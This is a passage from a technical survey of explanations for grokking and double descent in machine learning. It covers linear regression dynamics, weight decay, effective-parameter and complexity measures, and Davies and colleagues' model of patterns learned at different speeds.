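If d is a tenth of n, this delay is less than one unit of time. It is about 14 units if d is half of n, 1,100 if d is 90% of n, and 210,000 if d is 99% of n. So grokking in this model can take arbitrarily long as the number of features approaches the number of samples from below.

This is the closest link between the two phenomena in linear regression, since the small eigenvalues that cause the delay also cause the double descent peak when the labels are noisy. But the link does not transfer easily to the networks in which researchers first saw grokking. Power and colleagues' transformer had more than 80 parameters per training equation, which puts it far past the interpolation threshold by a simple count. In Levi and colleagues' model, when the number of features d exceeds the number of samples n, the test loss without weight decay levels off above zero, at 1 − n/d of its starting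 value. With 1.5 features per sample, that is a third.

Levi and colleagues measure accuracy with an error threshold, which makes the late improvement look more sudden than it is. The delay also depends on how many numbers the model predicts at once, partly because this changes the accuracy measure. As the number of outputs increases, the delay first grows because learning slows down, then vanishes because accuracy is close to 100% almost from the beginning.

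The threshold does not create the whole delay, because the test loss falls later than the training loss. But Levi and colleagues say that their mechanism is not a general theory of grokking, since their test loss never rises before it falls and their model does not develop the special weight structures that researchers have found in networks that grok. They got similar results in a network with one hidden layer and a nonlinear activation function, but in a setting where a wide network behaves much like a linear model.

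### Forgetting the starting weights

When d exceeds n, the training data do not constrain every direction. Along an unconstrained direction, μ = 0 and the formula reduces to (w₀ − w\*)² at all times. Advani and Saxe call these directions a frozen subspace. Large random starting weights add error there that training does not remove, so they recommend starting with small weights.

Weight decay of strength L shrinks each weight at rate L, in addition to any movement caused by the data. The weight along a direction with eigenvalue μ then approaches μ/(μ + L) times its best-fitting value, and its distance from that limit shrinks at rate μ + L. The weight along a direction that the data doesn't constrain decays to zero at rate L.

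Suppose the true weights along two directions are zero, but the starting weights give each a squared error of 100. With L = 0.01, a direction with μ = 1 takes about 5 units of time to reach a squared error of 0.01 if there is no noise, while an unconstrained direction takes about 460. The model therefore fits the data early but keeps making large test errors until weight decay has erased its random starting weights, which looks like grokking.

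This kind of late improvement is limited because the data contain no information about the true weight, w\*, along an unconstrained direction. If w\* is not zero, weight decay removes the error caused by the starting weight but leaves an error of w\*². In Levi and colleagues' model, the starting and true weights are equally large on average, so weight decay can remove only half of the error along these directions. For the same reason, the minimum-norm solution in the earlier formulas for model size misses part of the signal.

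Xu, Vardi and Safran (2026), in *To Grok Grokking*, turned this mechanism into a proof of grokking in ridge regression. They assume that a linear function of d features computes every label exactly. The features have length at most b, which means that b² is the largest possible sum of their squares, and the starting weights are independent Gaussian variables with variance v. The proof also requires

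- enough samples, on the order of b⁴‖w\*‖⁴/ε² or more, where ‖w\*‖ is the norm of the true weights and ε is the target error
- enough features beyond the number of samples, so that the random starting weights along unconstrained directions cause a large test error
- sufficiently weak weight decay and small steps.

With high probability, the training loss then stays below ε after at most

ln(6b²‖w₀‖²/ε)/(2ημ)

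steps, where μ is the smallest non-zero eigenvalue and ‖w₀‖ is the starting norm. The test error stays above a chosen level c for at least

ln(R)/(4ηL) steps, with R = (d − n)v/(2(√(c/a) + ‖w\*‖)²)

where a is the smallest eigenvalue of the features' covariance over all possible inputs. Eventually, the test error falls below ε and stays there. Weaker weight decay lengthens the second bound without affecting the first, so the delay can be arbitrarily long. Larger starting weights lengthen both bounds, but only logarithmically.

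The experiments show how much of the late improvement is forgetting. By default, Xu and colleagues used 100 samples, 1,000 features, a weight decay of 0.0001 and a step size of 1, and they set both thresholds at 0.01. For Gaussian features, their bounds imply that the model fits the training data within roughly 1,500 steps but does not generalise for at least 12,000. The formula for unconstrained directions predicts that it actually generalises at around 23,000 steps.

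But the true weights in this experiment are small, so a model that always predicted zero would have a test error of only 0.001, a tenth of the threshold for generalising. The trained model ends at about 0.0009, so nearly all of the late improvement comes from removing the random starting weights, and hardly any from learning the rule. The theorem also covers tasks in which the model must learn something substantial, for instance when the label depends mainly on a feature with high variance. Even there, the provable delay comes from the slow decay of the starting weights.

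This makes the proof more relevant to Liu and colleagues' experiments with unusually large starting weights than to the discovery of a rule for modular addition. In Xu and colleagues' account of the two stages, a model trained with weak weight decay first reaches the solution that training without weight decay would find from the same random weights. It ends near the solution that training would have found if the weights had started at zero. Starting from zero would therefore remove the delay, and in their view grokking results from particular training conditions that researchers can avoid.

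The dependence on weight decay also appeared when they trained both layers of a nonlinear network to output zero for every input. Their proof does not cover noisy labels, and they report that, with their methods, an arbitrarily small weight decay might prevent generalisation entirely when the labels do not exactly follow a linear rule. This is consistent with the formula above, because a model with small eigenvalues fits more of the noise the longer it trains.

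### Grokking near linear separability

Grokking in a linear model can also involve a rise in test loss. Beck, Levi and Bar Sinai (2024), in *Grokking at the Edge of Linear Separability*, studied logistic regression, which adds up weighted features and converts the total into the probability of one of two classes. In their task, the classes form two clouds of points that are well separated along one axis and vary randomly in d other directions unrelated to the class. To generalise, a model must rely on the first axis and largely ignore the rest.

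They show that this task is equivalent to a simpler one, in which all N training points have the same label and are scattered randomly around the origin in d dimensions. The model has a weight for each dimension and a bias, a constant that it adds to every score. The bias corresponds to the useful axis. A model that gives all points the same answer generalises perfectly, so the bias must become much larger than the weights.

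Whether the model eventually classifies new points correctly depends on whether some flat boundary through the origin has all the training points on one side. If it does, the model can also fit the training points with its weights, which grow without limit along with the bias, and it never stops misclassifying some new points. If no such boundary exists, the weights settle at finite values while the bias keeps growing, and test accuracy approaches 100%. In very large random datasets, such a boundary almost certainly exists if d is more than half of N, and almost certainly does not if d is less than half.

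Grokking occurs just below this critical ratio. A version with two points in one dimension shows why. Suppose one point is at −1 and the other at 0.5, and the model should give both a negative score. A positive weight lowers the score of the first point but raises that of the second, so the weight settles at about 0.46. If the second point is at 0.04, a positive weight raises its score much less, and the weight settles at about 3.1. If both points are on the same side of zero, the weight never stops growing. Near the critical ratio, the model therefore behaves for a long time as if it were going to overfit permanently.

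A nearly critical ratio is not enough for a long delay under plain gradient descent. The random variation in the irrelevant directions must also be large, so that the weights along them grow quickly while the bias lags behind. Beck and colleagues found that the delay became extremely long only when both conditions held. The test loss rose before it fell, so this form of grokking is not merely an effect of how one measures accuracy. (With Adam, an algorithm that adapts the step size for each weight, they saw substantial grokking even with moderate variation.)

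Beck and colleagues compare the delay in grokking to critical slowing down in physics, where a system near a transition takes a very long time to settle. They interpret the critical ratio as an interpolation threshold and conjecture that grokking generally happens near such thresholds. They mention proposals that link double descent to critical points, but leave a proof of the connection to future work.

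This ratio is an interpolation threshold only in a loose sense. The model can interpolate on both sides of it, because the bias alone can fit every training point in the simplified task. Crossing the ratio changes whether the model can also fit the points using only the irrelevant directions. The result supports a broader version of the interpolation account, in which the delay is longest when a bad solution is only just unstable, but it does not show that grokking and the peak in double descent happen at the same threshold in a neural network.

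Perfect generalisation also depends on the clouds being narrow along the useful axis. When Beck and colleagues made them wider, accuracy still improved late but levelled off below 100%, and test loss eventually rose again.

### Two speeds and two phases

The linear models fit the data in an early stage, and a later stage determines how well they generalise. Other researchers have proposed similar stages for neural networks in general.

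*A Dynamic View of the Double Descent* (Borkar, 2025) divides a network's parameters into a group that strongly affects the loss and a group that affects it weakly. Gradient descent changes the first group quickly and the second slowly. The loss first falls as the fast parameters approach the best values given the current slow ones. It falls again later as the slow parameters improve and the fast ones adjust to them.

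Between these stages, both groups change at comparable rates, and neither approximation holds. Borkar compares the loss surface at this point to a narrow valley, where gradient descent zigzags between the steep sides while moving slowly along the floor. He argues that random and systematic errors accumulate over these steps and make the loss rise for a while.

Given Borkar's assumptions, the fast and slow stages follow from established theory, but his argument for the rise between them is informal. He calls the whole account "part rigorous and part qualitative" and reports no experiments. He also describes double descent as a rise in training error, whereas in the experiments of Nakkiran and colleagues, test error rose while large networks continued to fit their training data better. The formula for linear regression produces this pattern too, and it involves no zigzagging because it assumes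 infinitely small steps and exact gradients. Borkar's mechanism is therefore not required for a peak, though it might add to one.

*A dynamical systems view of training generative models and the memorization phenomenon* (2026) presents the same division as a stylised explanation of phenomena such as grokking and double descent. It cautions that real networks may have more than two speeds, or even a continuous range. Linear regression already has a range of speeds, each set by an eigenvalue.

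De Mello Koch and Ghosh (2025) give a more experimental account in *A Two-Phase Perspective on Deep Learning Dynamics*. They propose that a network first fits the training data quickly, then slowly discards information it does not need, which they call compression. They measure this with mutual information, which indicates how much one can learn about an input from the values in one of the network's layers. Mutual information should rise during fitting and fall during compression.

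They trained small transformers without weight decay for a million steps on two tasks, modular division and combining permutations of five objects. On division, the training error was close to zero after about 5,000 steps, and the network finished generalising at around 100,000. The mutual information began to fall at about the same time as the test error began its second descent, between 1,000 and 10,000 steps. On permutations, both changes came much later, at around 100,000 steps. In each task, the mutual information stopped changing at about the time the network finished generalising.

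De Mello Koch and Ghosh conclude that grokking, double descent and compression are closely related. But their grokking and double descent curves are the test accuracy and test error of the same training run, so they had to change at similar times. The match with mutual information is more informative, because it comes from a separate measurement inside the network. However, it was observed on two arithmetic tasks, and it does not show that compression causes generalisation. The study also does not test an ordinary case of double descent, such as an image classifier trained on wrong labels.

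### What fixed features leave out

In all the linear models above, the features stay fixed throughout training. This matters most for grokking on arithmetic tables. If a linear model has a separate feature for each entry in a division table, each training equation determines the weight of one feature and doesn't affect the weights for the held-out entries. Those weights keep their starting values, or decay to zero with weight decay, so the model can never predict a missing answer.

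To generalise, a model needs features that different entries share, so that known answers constrain unknown ones. A linear model must have these features from the start, but the transformers that Nanda and colleagues examined developed them during training, as a few frequencies. In the formula, learning new features changes the directions and eigenvalues, so the training data can constrain predictions it did not affect before. The limit on what a linear model can learn about unconstrained directions then no longer applies.

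Linear models with fixed features also don't capture everything that happens in double descent. Kubo and colleagues found that correctly labeled and mislabeled images of the same class gradually came to produce different activity in their networks' hidden layers. If the features were fixed, this activity would stay the same throughout training, and only how the last layer uses it could change.

Part of the interpolation account extends to networks that learn features. *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* (2025) proves that with very weak weight decay, training has two stages even in nonlinear models. At first, the weights closely follow the path they would take without weight decay. Over a much longer time, they then move among points where the unpenalised training loss is stationary, in directions that reduce the weight norm. Weight decay can therefore keep changing a network after it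 has stopped improving on its training data.

However, as Xu and colleagues point out, this result does not prove that the early solution generalises badly or that the later one generalises well. That depends on the task, and in some tasks the minimum-norm solution only memorises. Interpolation explains why a model can keep changing after it has fitted its data and, in linear regression, why the slowest changes happen near the threshold. For a network that learns its own features, we would also have to explain why its later solutions contain a more general rule.

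## Can redundant parameters explain both?

Past the interpolation threshold, a model can fit its training data in many ways, but this alone doesn't explain why any of them should be simple. One proposed reason is that the model has redundant parameters, more than it needs to fit the data, and that these let it reach a simpler function than a model that is barely large enough. A larger model would then do better because it has more spare parameters. A network that groks would still have room for a simple solution after memorising its data.

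### When copies make a rule cheaper

Suppose one feature with a weight of 1 predicts every label correctly. If the model has k identical copies of this feature, any weights that sum to 1 give the same predictions. The minimum-norm solution gives each copy a weight of 1/k, so the squared norm falls from 1 to k × 1/k², or 1/k.

This matters when the rule competes with memorisation. Suppose there are n training samples, and the useful feature equals the label, which is 1 or −1. Each sample also has a private feature, which is 1 for that sample and 0 for all others, including new ones. The model can memorise a label by putting weight on the private feature. If the copies of the useful feature have a total weight of r, each private feature must supply the remaining 1 − r, and the squared norm is

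r²/k + n(1 − r)²

This is smallest when r = nk/(nk + 1). On new samples, the private features are all zero, so the model predicts r times the correct label. With five samples, r is about 0.83 for one copy and 0.99 for 20 copies. Doubling the number of copies helps as much as doubling the number of samples, because r depends only on their product.

However, redundancy helps the rule only if the rule has more copies than the private features do. If every private feature also comes in k copies, both terms shrink equally, and r is n/(n + 1) for any k. In terms of Varma and colleagues' efficiency argument, redundancy favors the rule only if it reduces the weight norm needed for the rule more than the weight norm needed for memorisation.

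The reduction in norm also depends on the copies already being there. A network with several layers has to build its features, so each path through it contributes a product of weights. A single path with two weights of 1 contributes 1 and has a squared norm of 2. If k paths split this contribution equally, each must contribute 1/k, so its two weights are 1/√k and the total squared norm is still 2. With three weights per path, splitting the contribution among eight paths doubles the squared norm. The simple argument from copies therefore applies to linear models and to networks whose features barely change, but not to neural networks in general.

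### Counting the directions that matter

Maddox, Benton and Wilson (2020), in *Rethinking Parameter Counting in Deep Models*, propose a measure that ignores spare parameters. It uses the curvature of the training loss, which is how sharply the loss bends as the weights move in a given direction. Where the curvature is high, the data determine the weights closely. Where it is near zero, the weights can move without affecting the fit. If hᵢ is the curvature along direction i and z is a positive constant, the effective dimensionality is the sum over all directions of

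hᵢ/(hᵢ + z)

Directions with curvature far above z count as almost 1, and those far below z as almost 0. For example, three directions with curvatures of 100, 1 and 0.01 have an effective dimensionality of 1.5 if z = 1.

Maddox and colleagues trained a network with 2,181 parameters to classify 1,000 points in a plane. They then moved its weights by half their norm within the 500 flattest directions, and the network still classified every point the same way. A move about 100 times smaller within the three sharpest directions changed its classifications substantially.

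They also trained ResNet-18 networks of different widths on CIFAR-100. Among the networks with a training loss close to zero, the wider ones had a lower effective dimensionality and a lower test loss. Among convolutional networks with the same number of parameters, wide, shallow networks had a higher effective dimensionality and a higher test loss than deeper ones. These results are useful because effective dimensionality is computed using only training data. But it can only compare models that already fit their data well, and rescaling the weights can change it even if the network's predictions stay the same.

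Their linear example shows another way spare parameters can help. It has 200 samples, 20 features that are noisy copies of the label, and a growing number of features that are pure noise. Test error shows double descent even though the number of useful features stays at 20. Together, the noise features act much like a ridge penalty. With m of them, the model can fit whatever the useful features leave unexplained by using m small weights, which is roughly equivalent to ridge regression with λ = m. This limits how much the useful weights fit errors in the labels, although too many noise features would shrink those weights too much.

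Maddox and colleagues report that effective dimensionality falls in this example too. In *A U-turn on Double Descent*, Curth, Jeffares and van der Schaar (2023) object that it cannot explain double descent in linear regression because it doesn't decrease past the threshold. The objection seems right for the standard definition. In linear regression, the curvatures are the eigenvalues of XᵀX, and adding a feature cannot lower the non-zero ones. With 100 samples, independent Gaussian features of variance 1 and z = 1, the effective dimensionality rises from about 90 at 100 features to about 99 at 200, while test error falls steeply. The fall that Maddox and colleagues report in the linear example probably depends on a different scaling or another choice in the calculation. This doesn't affect the results for ResNet-18, where the curvatures come from a network that learned its features.

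### Does double descent need a new theory?

*Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* uses these findings to argue that existing theory already covers double descent. As a network grows, flat solutions take up a larger share of the space of weights that fit the data, so training is more likely to reach one. Flat solutions are also easier to compress, because rounding the weights along a flat direction barely increases the loss.

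An established theorem connects compression to test error. If one can store a trained classifier in C bits, using a coding scheme fixed in advance, then with probability at least 1 − δ

test error ≤ training error + √((C ln 2 + 2 ln C + ln(1/δ))/2n)

For instance, a classifier that makes no errors on 50,000 training images and compresses to 8,000 bits has a test error of at most about 24%, with 95% probability. At 100,000 bits, the limit is 83%. The number of parameters does not appear in the formula, so a larger network can have a lower limit than a smaller one if it compresses to fewer bits. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* cites a calculation of this kind, which shows that a network with millions of parameters has a test error of at most 16.6% on CIFAR-10.

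The theorem shows that a compressible model with low training error will generalise, but not that training will find such a model. The paper calls it an open question why larger networks seem to tend towards compressible solutions. The best support for the volume explanation is an experiment cited in the paper, in which researchers drew weights at random until they found a setting with a low training loss. These networks generalised about as well as some trained ones, so good solutions cannot be very rare among those that fit the data. The theorem is also compatible with grokking, but the paper offers no explanation of grokking.

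### Two kinds of complexity on one axis

Curth and colleagues challenge parameter counting more directly. They argue that double descent appears in trees, boosting (which adds small trees one after another to correct earlier errors) and linear regression because researchers plot two kinds of complexity on a single axis.

The clearest case is Belkin and colleagues' experiment with decision trees. They first added leaves, the end points that give a tree's predictions, to a single tree. Since a tree cannot have more useful leaves than training samples, they then added more trees and averaged their predictions. Test error showed double descent when plotted against the total number of leaves. Curth and colleagues varied the two quantities separately. Adding leaves to a fixed number of trees gave a U-shaped or L-shaped error curve, while adding trees with a fixed number of leaves only lowered the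 error. They could move or remove the peak by switching from adding leaves to adding trees at a different point.

When a linear regression has more features than its n training samples, the minimum-norm solution fits only n combinations of those features. Curth and colleagues prove that this solution gives the same predictions as a two-step procedure. The procedure first finds n directions that describe the training inputs, without using the labels, and then fits one weight to each direction. Adding features past the threshold improves the directions but doesn't increase the number of fitted weights.

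They again varied the number of fitted directions and the number of features separately, on handwritten digits. The error followed a U-shaped curve as they fitted more directions, and it fell as they added features while keeping the number of directions fixed. By switching back and forth between the two, they could create several peaks. The second descent could occur even in models that never fit their training data exactly.

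This agrees with the redundancy account, since the spare features improve the fit without making it more flexible. The usual peak is still real, though. As features are added to an ordinary minimum-norm regression, it passes from the first kind of complexity to the second at exactly n features, and the test error rises there.

### Effective parameters

To put all these models on one scale, Curth and colleagues use the fact that each prediction is a weighted sum of the training labels. If aᵢ(x) is the weight of label i in the prediction for input x, the effective number of parameters is

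n × the average over inputs of (a₁(x)² + … + aₙ(x)²)

With 100 samples, a model that copies the label of the most similar sample has 100 effective parameters. One that averages the labels of the five most similar samples has 20, and one that always predicts the average of all the labels has 1. Averaging over more labels makes the function smoother and lowers the number of effective parameters.

One can calculate this for training inputs or for new ones, and the difference is important. For the linear regression models in the earlier table, with 100 samples and independent Gaussian features, the average values are as follows:

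| Features | Effective parameters on training inputs | Effective parameters on new inputs | Excess error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 11 | 0.03 |
| 50 | 50 | 102 | 0.26 |
| 90 | 90 | 1,000 | 2.50 |
| 110 | 100 | 1,111 | 2.87 |
| 200 | 100 | 101 | 0.75 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 11 | 0.93 |

Past the threshold, the number stays at 100 on training inputs because each prediction reproduces that sample's own label. On new inputs, it peaks at the threshold and then falls, so by this measure a model with 1,000 features is about as simple as one with 10.

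When Curth and colleagues plotted test error against effective parameters on new inputs, the double descent curves became U-shaped for all three kinds of model. The three largest models in the table also form a U, with errors of 0.93, 0.75 and 2.87 at 11, 101 and 1,111 effective parameters. But they don't lie on the same curve as the small models. The models with 10 and 1,000 features have almost the same number of effective parameters but very different errors, because the larger one misses most of the true weights.

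Allerbo and Schön (2026), in *A Rigorous, Tractable Measure of Model Complexity*, object that this measure comes close to defining complexity as test error, so that double descent disappears by construction. The table partly supports them. In this example, the error caused by label noise is exactly s²/n times the number of effective parameters on new inputs, so the measure must peak where label noise adds the most error. However, the measure leaves out the error from missed weights and can be computed without test labels. It therefore describes well how a model amplifies noise, but is a poor independent explanation of why test error peaks.

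### A measure that keeps some double descent

Allerbo and Schön want to measure how flexible a model is, as opposed to how complicated the function it has learned is. Their measure compares the lists of features that a model computes for different inputs. For each pair of inputs, it takes the angle between the two lists, and the complexity is

1 − the average of cos²(angle)

If all the lists point in the same direction, the complexity is 0 and changing the prediction for one input changes the predictions for all the others. If they are all perpendicular, the complexity is 1 and the model can set each prediction independently. Adding exact copies of a single feature leaves the complexity at 0. With d independent Gaussian features of equal variance, the complexity is 1 − 1/d, so it keeps rising with d past the interpolation threshold, while test error peaks and then falls.

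Allerbo and Schön still found double descent in linear models with random features and in random forests when they plotted test error against their measure. This contradicts the claim that double descent in such models appears only because the horizontal axis was badly chosen.

The result was different for neural networks and boosted trees, whose features change during training. For these, complexity was averaged over all of training, with more weight given to the steps that lowered the loss most. In a network trained on small photographs, test error showed double descent as the number of hidden neurons grew. But the measured complexity eventually fell as the network got larger, and the double descent disappeared when test error was plotted against complexity.

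They also noticed a flaw in one of Belkin and colleagues' original experiments on handwritten digits. Each network below the threshold started from the trained weights of the next smaller network, while those above it started from random weights. The second descent began exactly where the starting method changed, so it may be an artefact of that change. This cannot explain the second descent on photographs, where Allerbo and Schön started all networks the same way.

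By both measures, large neural networks can use their extra parameters to learn something simpler, but the two give different results for linear models. Whether double descent conflicts with the classical U-shaped curve therefore depends on how one defines complexity. Under any definition, test error can rise and fall as a model gets larger.

### One measure for both phenomena

*Deep Learning Through A Telescoping Lens* (Jeffares, Curth and van der Schaar, 2024) extends the effective number of parameters to neural networks. A network's predictions are not simple weighted sums of the training labels, but each small training step changes them in an approximately linear way. Adding up these changes expresses the final prediction as a weighted sum of labels, plus a contribution from the random starting weights. With small steps, this was orders of magnitude more accurate than a single linear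 approximation to the whole of training.

To study double descent, Jeffares and colleagues trained networks with one hidden layer to tell cats from dogs. As the networks became wider, their effective number of parameters kept rising on training images, but on test images it fell after the interpolation threshold, as it does in linear regression.

They then tracked the same two quantities during grokking on two tasks. One was Kumar and colleagues' quadratic target, where the weight norm rises as the network generalises. The other was a version of Liu and colleagues' handwritten-digit experiment, where unusually large starting weights shrink during training. In both, test error fell late, and the fall coincided with a growing gap between effective parameters on training and test data. When the researchers changed the training setup to delay generalisation, the gap also opened later.

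The same measurement tracks the late improvement in both phenomena, including in two cases of grokking where the weight norm moves in opposite directions. This is some of the best evidence for a common description of grokking and double descent, but it is weaker evidence for a common cause. A network that groks has the same spare parameters throughout training, so something else must determine when it begins to use them well.

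The digit experiment suggests that the starting weights can matter more. With ordinary starting weights, the network generalised in about 100 steps instead of 100,000 and used far fewer effective parameters. Also restricting its outputs to between 0 and 1, the range of the labels, made the learned function simpler still. Jeffares and colleagues explain that a network with very large starting weights makes very large initial predictions and has to learn to cancel them.

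Spare parameters can therefore be harmful. As in linear regression, large random starting weights can increase error on new data without affecting the training loss.

### Complexity during grokking

DeMoss, Sapora and colleagues (2024), in *The Complexity Dynamics of Grokking*, measured a network's complexity as its compressed size. Ordinary file compression hardly works on the weights because they contain a lot of random detail from initialization and training. The researchers therefore rounded the weights and replaced large weight matrices with simpler approximations, searching for the settings that gave the smallest file while changing the loss by less than a fixed amount. This compressed the networks 30 to 40 times better than simpler methods.

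They applied this to small transformers learning addition, subtraction, multiplication and division modulo 113. In regularised networks, complexity rose while the networks memorised the training data and fell as they generalised. Without regularisation, the networks never generalised and their complexity usually stayed high. The rise and fall appeared at several limits on how much the loss could change, so it doesn't depend on one particular limit.

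This fits the idea that a network replaces many stored answers with one short rule. But the compressed networks were still too large for the compression theorem to guarantee anything. For addition, with about 2,550 training equations, a network would have to fit into roughly 900 bytes before the theorem could rule out a test error of 100%. Just listing the training answers would take about 2,200 bytes. The measured fall in complexity therefore describes what happened without proving that the network had to generalise.

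DeMoss and colleagues also trained networks with a penalty on complexity. The method added noise to the weights during training, which prevents them from storing fine detail, and favoured weight matrices that simpler ones can approximate. These networks grokked and ended up more compressible than networks with weight decay alone. However, the method also included weight decay, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of lower complexity. It is unclear why the unregularised networks failed, since the rounding errors that Prieto and colleagues described can stop such networks from learning whether or not they could reach a simple solution. DeMoss and colleagues call for a theory that covers double descent as well, but they did not test double descent.

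### Does redundancy explain the delay?

In the example with private features, copies of the useful feature don't delay generalisation. Gradient descent from zero changes all k copies at once, so their total weight grows k times as fast as the weight of a single copy would for the same error. The total weight on the useful feature and the weight on each private feature grow in a fixed ratio of nk to 1, so training and test error fall at the same time, and sooner with more copies. Redundancy isn't necessary for a delay either, as Levi and colleagues found long delays in linear models with slightly fewer features than samples.

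A delay can arise if the rule needs several parts that are useless alone. Suppose the rule's contribution to the correct answer is the product of two weights, each starting at 0.01, and the target is 1. Each weight grows at a rate proportional to the other, so the product hardly changes at first, then rises quickly and levels off. Gradient descent on half the squared error takes about 4.6 units of time to bring the product from 0.0001 to 0.5, compared with about 0.7 for a single weight starting at zero. With 100 such pairs in parallel, the time falls to about 2.3, so redundancy again shortens the delay.

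This slow start looks like grokking only if the network can meanwhile fit the training data another way. An added weight that memorises the answer for one training example could do this. It would start at zero and soon supply nearly all of the answer, while the product had grown only to about 0.0007. The training error would then be zero, so it would no longer drive the product to grow. With 100 pairs, the rule would supply about 6.5% of the answer at this point, still far too little to generalise. Weight decay or some other influence has to move the network from the memorised solution to the rule.

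Spare parameters can therefore make the general rule easier to find, but they also provide the capacity to memorise the data first. An experiment on smaller networks suggests that this capacity to memorise can be important in grokking. *Bridging Lottery Ticket and Grokking* (2023) takes a network at the point where it begins to generalise and keeps only a subset of its connections, which it calls a "grokked ticket". Networks trained with only these connections had a much shorter delay and generalised sooner than dense networks with the same weight norm.

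The comparison with dense networks suggests that the weight norm is not the only cause. The paper also compares the tickets with equally sparse networks, to separate the benefit of having fewer connections from that of having the right ones. It argues that the arrangement of the connections must explain the shorter delay if neither a lower norm nor sparsity does. But choosing this arrangement requires a network that has already started to generalise, so part of the search happens before the smaller network begins training. Without this head start, a small network may not find the rule at all, even if the rule needs only a few connections.

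## Are both caused by patterns learned at different speeds?

Spare parameters let a network both memorise its data and find a general rule, but they don't determine when it moves from memorising to using the rule. Davies and colleagues attribute the timing to how quickly the network learns different patterns. They argue that in both grokking and epoch-wise double descent, training eventually favours patterns that are learned slowly but generalise well over faster-learned ones that don't.

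Davies and colleagues first presented this idea at a 2022 workshop on machine-learning safety, with a mathematical model that produces both curves. Learning speeds probably matter in both. But the researchers assume much of what their model would need to explain, and later measurements inside networks suggest that the slow process is not always the same.

### A model with three patterns

In the model, a pattern is any way a network has of getting answers right, such as a rule of thumb or a store of memorised examples. At time t, pattern i gives the right answer to a training example with probability

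pᵢ(t) = γᵢ / (1 + exp(−αᵢ(t − bᵢ)))

This is an S-shaped curve that rises towards γᵢ, the largest share of examples the pattern can predict correctly. It reaches half of γᵢ at time bᵢ, and αᵢ sets how steeply it rises. For example, with γᵢ = 0.8, bᵢ = 5 and αᵢ = 2, the pattern correctly predicts about 10% of the examples at time 4, 40% at time 5 and 70% at time 6.

The network gets a training example right if at least one pattern does. The model assumes that the patterns succeed independently of one another, so with n patterns

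training accuracy = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

For test accuracy, each pattern also has a number gᵢ between 0 and 1, which is how often its answers are right on new data. Let P(A) be the probability that the patterns in a set A succeed and all others fail. Let G(A) be the average of gᵢ over the patterns in A. Then

test accuracy = the sum of P(A) × G(A) over all sets A

For example, suppose two patterns each cover half of the cases, and the first is always right on new data (g = 1) while the second is always wrong (g = 0). A quarter of the cases have only the first pattern, and the network gets these right. Another quarter have both, and it gets half of these right. It gets the quarter with only the second pattern wrong, and we assume the quarter with neither pattern also counts as wrong. Test accuracy is therefore 0.375, while training accuracy is 0.75.

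The model can also include a preferred pattern k. If k is in A, then G(A) = gₖ, so k overrides all the other patterns. This rule represents the network's inductive bias, a built-in tendency to favour some solutions over others.

Davies and colleagues use three patterns:

- The heuristic is fast to learn and generalises well. In the division table, it is the rule that zero divided by anything is zero.
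- The overfitting pattern takes somewhat longer and generalises badly.
- The slow general pattern takes longest and generalises well. It is the preferred pattern.

### Both curves in numbers

Suppose the heuristic and the slow pattern are always right on new data, and the overfitting pattern is always wrong on new data but eventually fits every training example.

For double descent, suppose the heuristic covers 80% of cases, which gives a test accuracy of 0.80. Once the overfitting pattern is fully learned, it interferes with the heuristic in half of those cases, and test accuracy falls to 0.40. The slow pattern then covers 90% of cases and overrides the other two patterns there. Accuracy on the remaining 10% is still 0.40, which adds 0.04 and brings the final accuracy to 0.94.

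In an example of grokking, the heuristic might cover only 2% of cases and the slow pattern all of them. Test accuracy would then be 0.02 at first, 0.01 after overfitting and 1.00 at the end.

The next table adds the timing. In both runs, the three patterns reach half their final level at times 5, 20 and 100, and their α values are 2, 1 and 0.1.

| Time | Double descent: training accuracy | Double descent: test accuracy | Grokking: training accuracy | Grokking: test accuracy |
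|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 20 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.51 | 0.02 |
| 30 | 1.00 | 0.40 | 1.00 | 0.01 |
| 80 | 1.00 | 0.46 | 1.00 | 0.13 |
| 120 | 1.00 | 0.88 | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| 200 | 1.00 | 0.94 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The two runs differ only in how many cases the heuristic and the slow pattern can cover. Davies and colleagues point out that one curve gradually becomes the other as these two numbers change. On this view, grokking is double descent with a heuristic that covers almost no cases and a slow pattern that covers all of them. To produce the longer delay typical of grokking, the slow pattern would also need a later midpoint.

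The division experiment fits the model fairly well, since the rule for zero accounts for the small early peak in accuracy. The fall after the peak matches less closely, because overfitting in the model spoils half of the answers the heuristic got right, while accuracy in the experiment fell on the equations that rule doesn't cover.

### What the preference rule assumes

This model's results depend heavily on the preference rule. Without it, the slow pattern and the overfitting pattern would count equally wherever both apply. At the end of the grokking run, the network would be right half the time in 98% of cases and two thirds of the time in the other 2%, where the heuristic also applies. Test accuracy would level off at about 0.50 instead of reaching 1.00. In the double descent run, it would recover only to 0.61, below the early peak of 0.80.

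If the overfitting pattern were the preferred one, final test accuracy would be zero in both runs. Davies and colleagues therefore assume that a network with a memorised answer for every training example ends up relying on a general rule, which is the puzzling part of grokking. They attribute this preference to inductive biases, but nothing in their model produces it.

Varma and colleagues' efficiency argument could fill this gap, since weight decay favours whichever solution needs smaller weights. The favoured solution would then depend on the amount of data, and below the critical dataset size it would be memorisation.

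The preference also acts too early in the model, where test accuracy rises as soon as the slow pattern begins to develop. In Nanda and colleagues' network, the rule was largely in place before the test loss fell. Davies and colleagues cite an earlier version of that research as support because it shows a slow general pattern developing. But it also indicates that part of the delay is the time the network needs to remove what it has memorised, whereas the overfitting pattern in the model never weakens.

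Other research also suggests that it should. Bertolotti and Cazzola (2026), in *A Survey on Grokking*, describe an experiment in which one small group of connections came to dominate a network as it generalised. Its weights grew sharply while those in the rest of the network shrank. De Mello Koch and Ghosh likewise compare the second stage of training to "forgetting". To include forgetting, the pattern-learning model would need a preference that changes over time, or an overfitting pattern that can decline.

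### What else the model leaves open

Each pattern has four adjustable numbers, so a model with three patterns has twelve, plus the choice of which pattern is preferred. With that many adjustable numbers, the model can unsurprisingly produce a curve that rises, falls and rises again. Producing this curve shows that a common explanation is possible, but it is weak evidence that the explanation is correct.

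The order in which the network learns the patterns is one of these free choices. If the slow pattern came before the overfitting pattern, test accuracy in the double descent example would rise from 0.80 to 0.98 and then fall to 0.94, with no second rise. The model does not explain why memorisation should come in between. Perhaps general patterns range from very easy to very hard, whereas examples are all about equally hard to memorise. A network would then learn the easy patterns first, memorise next and learn the hard patterns last.

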